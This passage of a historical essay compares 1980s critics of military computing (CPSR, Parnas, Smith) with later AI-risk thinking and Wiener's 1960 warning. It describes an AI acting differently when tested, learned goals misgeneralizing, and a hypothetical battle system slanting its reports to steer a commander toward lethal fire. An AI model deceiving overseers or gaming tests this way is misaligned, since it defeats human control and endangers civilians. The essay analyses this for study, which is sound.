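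CPSR's warning about unforeseen situations, such as the moonrise that triggered a false alarm from the Greenland radar, also applies to programs that learn from examples. Researchers now also worry that a program will keep its skill in new conditions but use it for the wrong purpose, a more specific failure that the radar did not show. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2022 with a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program dodged the obstacles as well as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

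CPSR and later writers on AI risk both feared decisions made too fast for people to check. For CPSR, the speed came from the weapons, and Smith could sensibly propose treaties to slow them down, because officers with more time would notice more mistakes. More time helps less in the AI-risk argument, because an officer with a week to review a machine's plan may still not understand it, or may depend on the same machine for the facts.

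Competition was the theme CPSR developed least. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman opened their article, reprinted in Computers and People, by comparing computer science in the 1980s with atomic physics in the 1940s. Each field was about 25 years old when it became the basis of the newest weapons. Writers on AI risk often make the same comparison, and argue that companies and governments will neglect safety for fear that a rival will finish first. CPSR complained that each new weapon provoked another, but did not suggest that computers might take control from either government.

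Some recent critics of military AI are closer to CPSR here than to Bostrom. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the United States is accepting lower safety and security standards for AI in its hurry to stay ahead of China, and that this may weaken its own defences. The paper attributes the danger to AI's "persistent lack of performance", which could cause deadly mistakes in critical infrastructure. That description is harder to defend now than it was for the expert systems of 1985, but a model that performs very well on most tasks can still be unfit for a particular military one.

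### What the campaign's texts leave out

None of the campaign's main texts describes a machine with aims of its own, though some passages come close. The main texts are the articles on Strategic Computing, Smith's paper on correctness, Parnas's essays and Borning's study of false alarms.

DARPA's plan gave the campaign its best opportunity to anticipate later arguments about AI risk. As CPSR quoted it, the plan called for a pilot's associate with the "ability to accept high-level goal statements". DARPA also expected automation to leave people free "to define objectives" and to make the most pressing judgements. A writer on AI risk would see defining objectives as the most dangerous part of the job, because a capable machine will act on whatever objective people state, including any mistakes in it. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted the phrase about goals but went on to discuss the machine's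 lack of common sense.

Smith came closer because his argument about partial models applies even to a responsible machine, so it does not depend on AI being weak. But that machine goes wrong through ignorance, while trying to do what people want. Borning's two warning systems could push each other towards war without malfunctioning, but neither would be aiming at war.

The campaign also never considered a machine that behaves differently when people test it. The Heritage Foundation had said that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one, and the critics had no reason to doubt this, because it was true of the software SDIO had in mind.

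A post from about 2017 on the Communications of the ACM blog gives an example of how the problem could arise. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to control their emissions properly only during official tests. The post passes on the observation that a learning program might have arrived at the same trick without anyone intending to deceive. If the program can detect the test and scores better by treating it differently, training may teach it to do so.

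The campaign arguably did not ignore dangers that grow with a machine's competence, since better weapons might well feed the arms race faster. But Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought the danger came from Soviet planners reacting to the weapon, or from American officials trusting it too much. They objected to the machine itself because it had too little knowledge.

### Two battle managers

The difference matters most when someone has to decide what to do. Suppose an aircraft-carrier group uses a battle-management system like the one DARPA proposed, and an enemy has put missiles on fishing boats.

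The first system has rules for warships, aircraft and submarines. It correctly classifies four boats as fishing boats and reports nothing, and the missiles hit the carrier. This is the kind of failure CPSR warned about, and the engineers know roughly how to respond. They can add better sensors, stage exercises with unusual attacks, and keep a human lookout who might wonder why the boats have no nets out.

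The second system understands the situation perfectly. Its designers have told it to keep the expected number of ships lost as low as possible. It calculates, accurately, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the four boats are armed, and that waiting to identify them would cost two ships if they are. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of

0.05 × 2 = 0.1 ships

while sinking the boats at once costs none. The system recommends sinking them, although there is a 95 per cent chance that this will kill four crews of fishermen. Nothing has malfunctioned. The designers forgot to say that fishermen matter.

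The designers could add a penalty for sinking civilian boats, just as Smith's programmer could rule out the factor 1, and then fix the next omission when it appeared. But this system also writes the reports that the commander reads. An order to hold fire raises the expected losses, so a report that makes the boats look more threatening, and that order less likely, scores better on the designers' measure. The more accurately the system predicts the commander's decisions, the better it can influence them.

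| Change | System that misses the attack | System that pursues its objective too well |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensors and more computing power | Helps | Does not correct the objective, and may produce more harmful plans |
| More varied exercises | Helps | Helps only if the system behaves the same way in exercises |
| Authority to fire without approval | Saves time, but lets mistakes through | Removes the main protection |
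| A person who must approve each shot | Helps if there is time to think | Helps if that person has another source of information |

CPSR's main recommendation, listed in the last row, was to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. This has some value against both systems, but most engineering remedies for the first system do little about the second. An official who had read only CPSR might reasonably conclude that a much more capable machine would be safer.

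### Wiener's warning of 1960

Critics of military computing could think about the second system before better machines existed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had described something very like it in *Science* on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine might act so quickly and irrevocably that nobody could step in before it finished. He wrote that people who used such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

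Wiener's main military example was a machine that learns strategy by playing war games, where the rules define what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, he wrote, the machine may find a policy that achieves a "nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, even the nation's survival. He also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water, cannot make it stop, and nearly drowns because it does the job so well. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, quotes both passages and describes their strong overlap with the forum's themes as striking.

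Wiener returned to the subject in a 1964 book. In a passage quoted by Brain Pickings, he imagined handing a decision to an "inexorable machine of which we must ask the right questions in advance" when people cannot easily tell friends from enemies and do not fully understand how the machine will reach its answer.

CPSR knew of Wiener, because it named an award after him. The expectation that AI would become very powerful was also public. Many AI researchers of the early 1980s thought machines would equal and surpass human mental abilities within fifty years. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that specialists had once spoken of replacing the human mind with more efficient electronic models and creating a new species for the planet. Edmund Berkeley's editorial on whether a machine would ever be as intelligent as a person appeared in *Computers and People* on the page before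 CPSR's article. According to the magazine's summary, he thought artificial and real intelligence differed mainly in degree and "calendar time".

### Parnas on artificial intelligence since 2017

In October 2017 Parnas published "The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence" in *Communications of the ACM*. He noted that famous people had expressed concern that AI would make humans superfluous, and wrote that his own concerns were different. He argued that AI methods lead to systems that are "untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous".

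Much of the article concerns heuristics, or rules of thumb. People can use these safely because most will refuse to follow a rule that tells them to do something stupid, but a computer will follow it anyway. Parnas accepted heuristics where a mistake cannot make the result wrong, such as in deciding which of several acceptable answers a program shows first. He put machine learning in the same category as heuristics, since a program that learns may have had incomplete or biased experience and may fail in unusual situations.

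Parnas took his examples from his student days and early career. In about 1964 a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built a small box that played a guessing game with coins. It beat everyone, and they thought it must be very intelligent. But it just remembered its opponent's past choices and assumed that the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew what was inside could beat it. A few years later Parnas examined a doctoral thesis on a program that was supposed to understand drawings and questions about them. It worked when its author demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it, he repeatedly made it fail. The student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users."

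Both stories fit his case against SDI well, although he did not draw the connection in the article. All of a missile shield's users would have been antagonistic, and they would have tried hard to find out how it worked.

Some of his evidence was already weak in 2017, and more of it has since proved wrong. He wrote that websites could keep programs out by asking visitors to read distorted letters because computers could not read them, but computers now can. He also saw no reason to think that simulating networks of neurons was a practical way to solve problems, but the models that now write most of the code at some large companies are based on such networks.

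His best point applies even when AI performs well. He wrote that some AI programs are dangerous because they "almost always work", so people come to depend on them. Users may not notice a failure, and if they do, they may no longer be able to manage without the program. The danger increases as the program becomes more competent, at least until it is perfect. But people create this danger by becoming less careful, without any persuasion from the program.

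Uri Kartoun, a reader, wrote to Communications of the ACM as if Parnas shared the fear that AI could make people superfluous. Parnas said he did not, in a reply printed in the journal's *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, and he told an audience in Montreal the same thing in June 2018. His slides, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), acknowledge that activists feared killer robots fighting wars without morality, and end with the advice "Fear sloppiness, not power." He also thought the right question was whether it is moral to use a given machine in a given situation, rather than whether a robot is moral.

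Parnas's position had not softened by 30 April 2025, when he spoke at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa. The abstract of that talk, *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software* (2025), states that AI software always has been and always will be untrustworthy. Parnas thought AI as such would be very difficult to regulate. He proposed stricter rules for all critical software, which would also protect people from dangerous AI.

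Such rules would prevent a good deal of harm from AI of either kind, since an untrustworthy program can do less damage if nobody puts it in charge of anything important. They would be less effective against a capable machine that gained influence through work nobody had classed as critical, such as writing the reports a commander reads. Many researchers on AI risk would gladly adopt Parnas's principle that "we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works". They study the inner workings of models partly because, like Parnas, they don't think good behaviour in tests is enough to justify trust.

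### Why the critics spoke of reliability

The most obvious explanation is the technology of the time. Expert systems ran on lists of rules, and it is hard to worry that a list of rules has hidden aims. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, Terry Winograd complained of the "patchwork rationality" of these programs. He saw a danger that the experts who supplied the rules would be cut off from consequences they had not foreseen. The state of the technology explains a lot, but Wiener gave his warning in 1960, when machines were far more primitive. The weakness of AI made that warning seem less urgent, but no harder to understand.

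The critics' authority also depended on what they knew as engineers. Finn and DuPont write that CPSR stood out among anti-nuclear groups because it questioned the reliability of the technology itself. Its members could speak about software errors from experience. Claims about the aims of a future machine would have been speculation, and their opponents would have said so. But this mainly explains what they said in public. Finn and DuPont's account of the members' private debates gives no sign that anyone thought military computing might work too well but kept quiet for tactical reasons.

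Nuclear war was a more pressing concern than machine intelligence. Thousands of warheads were ready to launch, and the computers that might set them off by mistake were already running. People who feared that a faulty chip could end civilisation within the year had little need to worry about more intelligent machines. Arms control also offered a remedy that required no theory of machine intelligence.

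Finally, the critics distrusted the publicity. Robert Cooper had promised Congress "superintelligent computers", and CPSR was trying to persuade people not to believe him. Warning that such computers might be too powerful would have meant conceding that they could be built. In 2023, Jacky still referred to the "wide-eyed claims" of the period when he looked back on his articles from the 1980s. At a 1984 panel of AI researchers, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems. The developer believed these programs already contained everything a person knew, and he kept insisting on this after Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet.

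Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the same panel that the public's fears of AI were as exaggerated as its hopes, and urged researchers to take the "Frankenstein" issue seriously, by which he meant people's fear of being replaced and out of work. Although the session was partly about people's worst fears, no one at it discussed a machine that resists its makers.

Parnas was still making the same argument in 2025, when expert systems and the Soviet Union were gone and AI was much more capable. The first and third explanations therefore cannot fully explain his view. Both before and after SDI, he believed that good engineering meant nobody should use a machine for important work without understanding it. That principle leaves little room for the idea that a well-understood purpose might itself be the problem. Other members may have had different reasons, but far less evidence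 survives of what they later thought about AI.

### Forerunner or false resemblance

The blog post that mentions Volkswagen presents Parnas as a model for people who want to talk about something other than AI risk. Its author thought that fears of machines taking over sounded like science fiction, and that "the most menacing risk is stuff that does not work." A note at the end praises Parnas for warning the public that SDI's goals were unattainable. The author supported a petition against autonomous weapons, but was astonished that it did not mention that the weapons might simply go wrong.

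As evidence of AI's limits, the post cites a mistake by Google's translation program, which reversed the meaning of a Russian sentence saying that Natasha loves Alex. The program relied on word order, but Russian uses word endings to show who loves whom. CPSR had also chosen automatic translation as its example of an unfulfilled promise of AI. Current models translate such sentences correctly. Critics who base their case against AI on its incompetence have to find new examples every few years, and this is getting harder.

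It is easier to argue that Wiener anticipated AI risk than that the campaign did, because he described a powerful machine with the wrong purpose. The case for CPSR and Parnas is that they asked what anyone could know about a complicated system before relying on it, and their answers apply even if the system is intelligent. Anyone trying to show that a very capable AI is safe runs into the same problems with proofs and tests.

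Researchers on AI risk inherited a substantial body of argument from the campaign, but it concerns the limits of assurance. The campaign said almost nothing about why a capable machine might act against its makers, or how they could keep control of it if it did. The researchers had to work that out themselves, with some help from Wiener.
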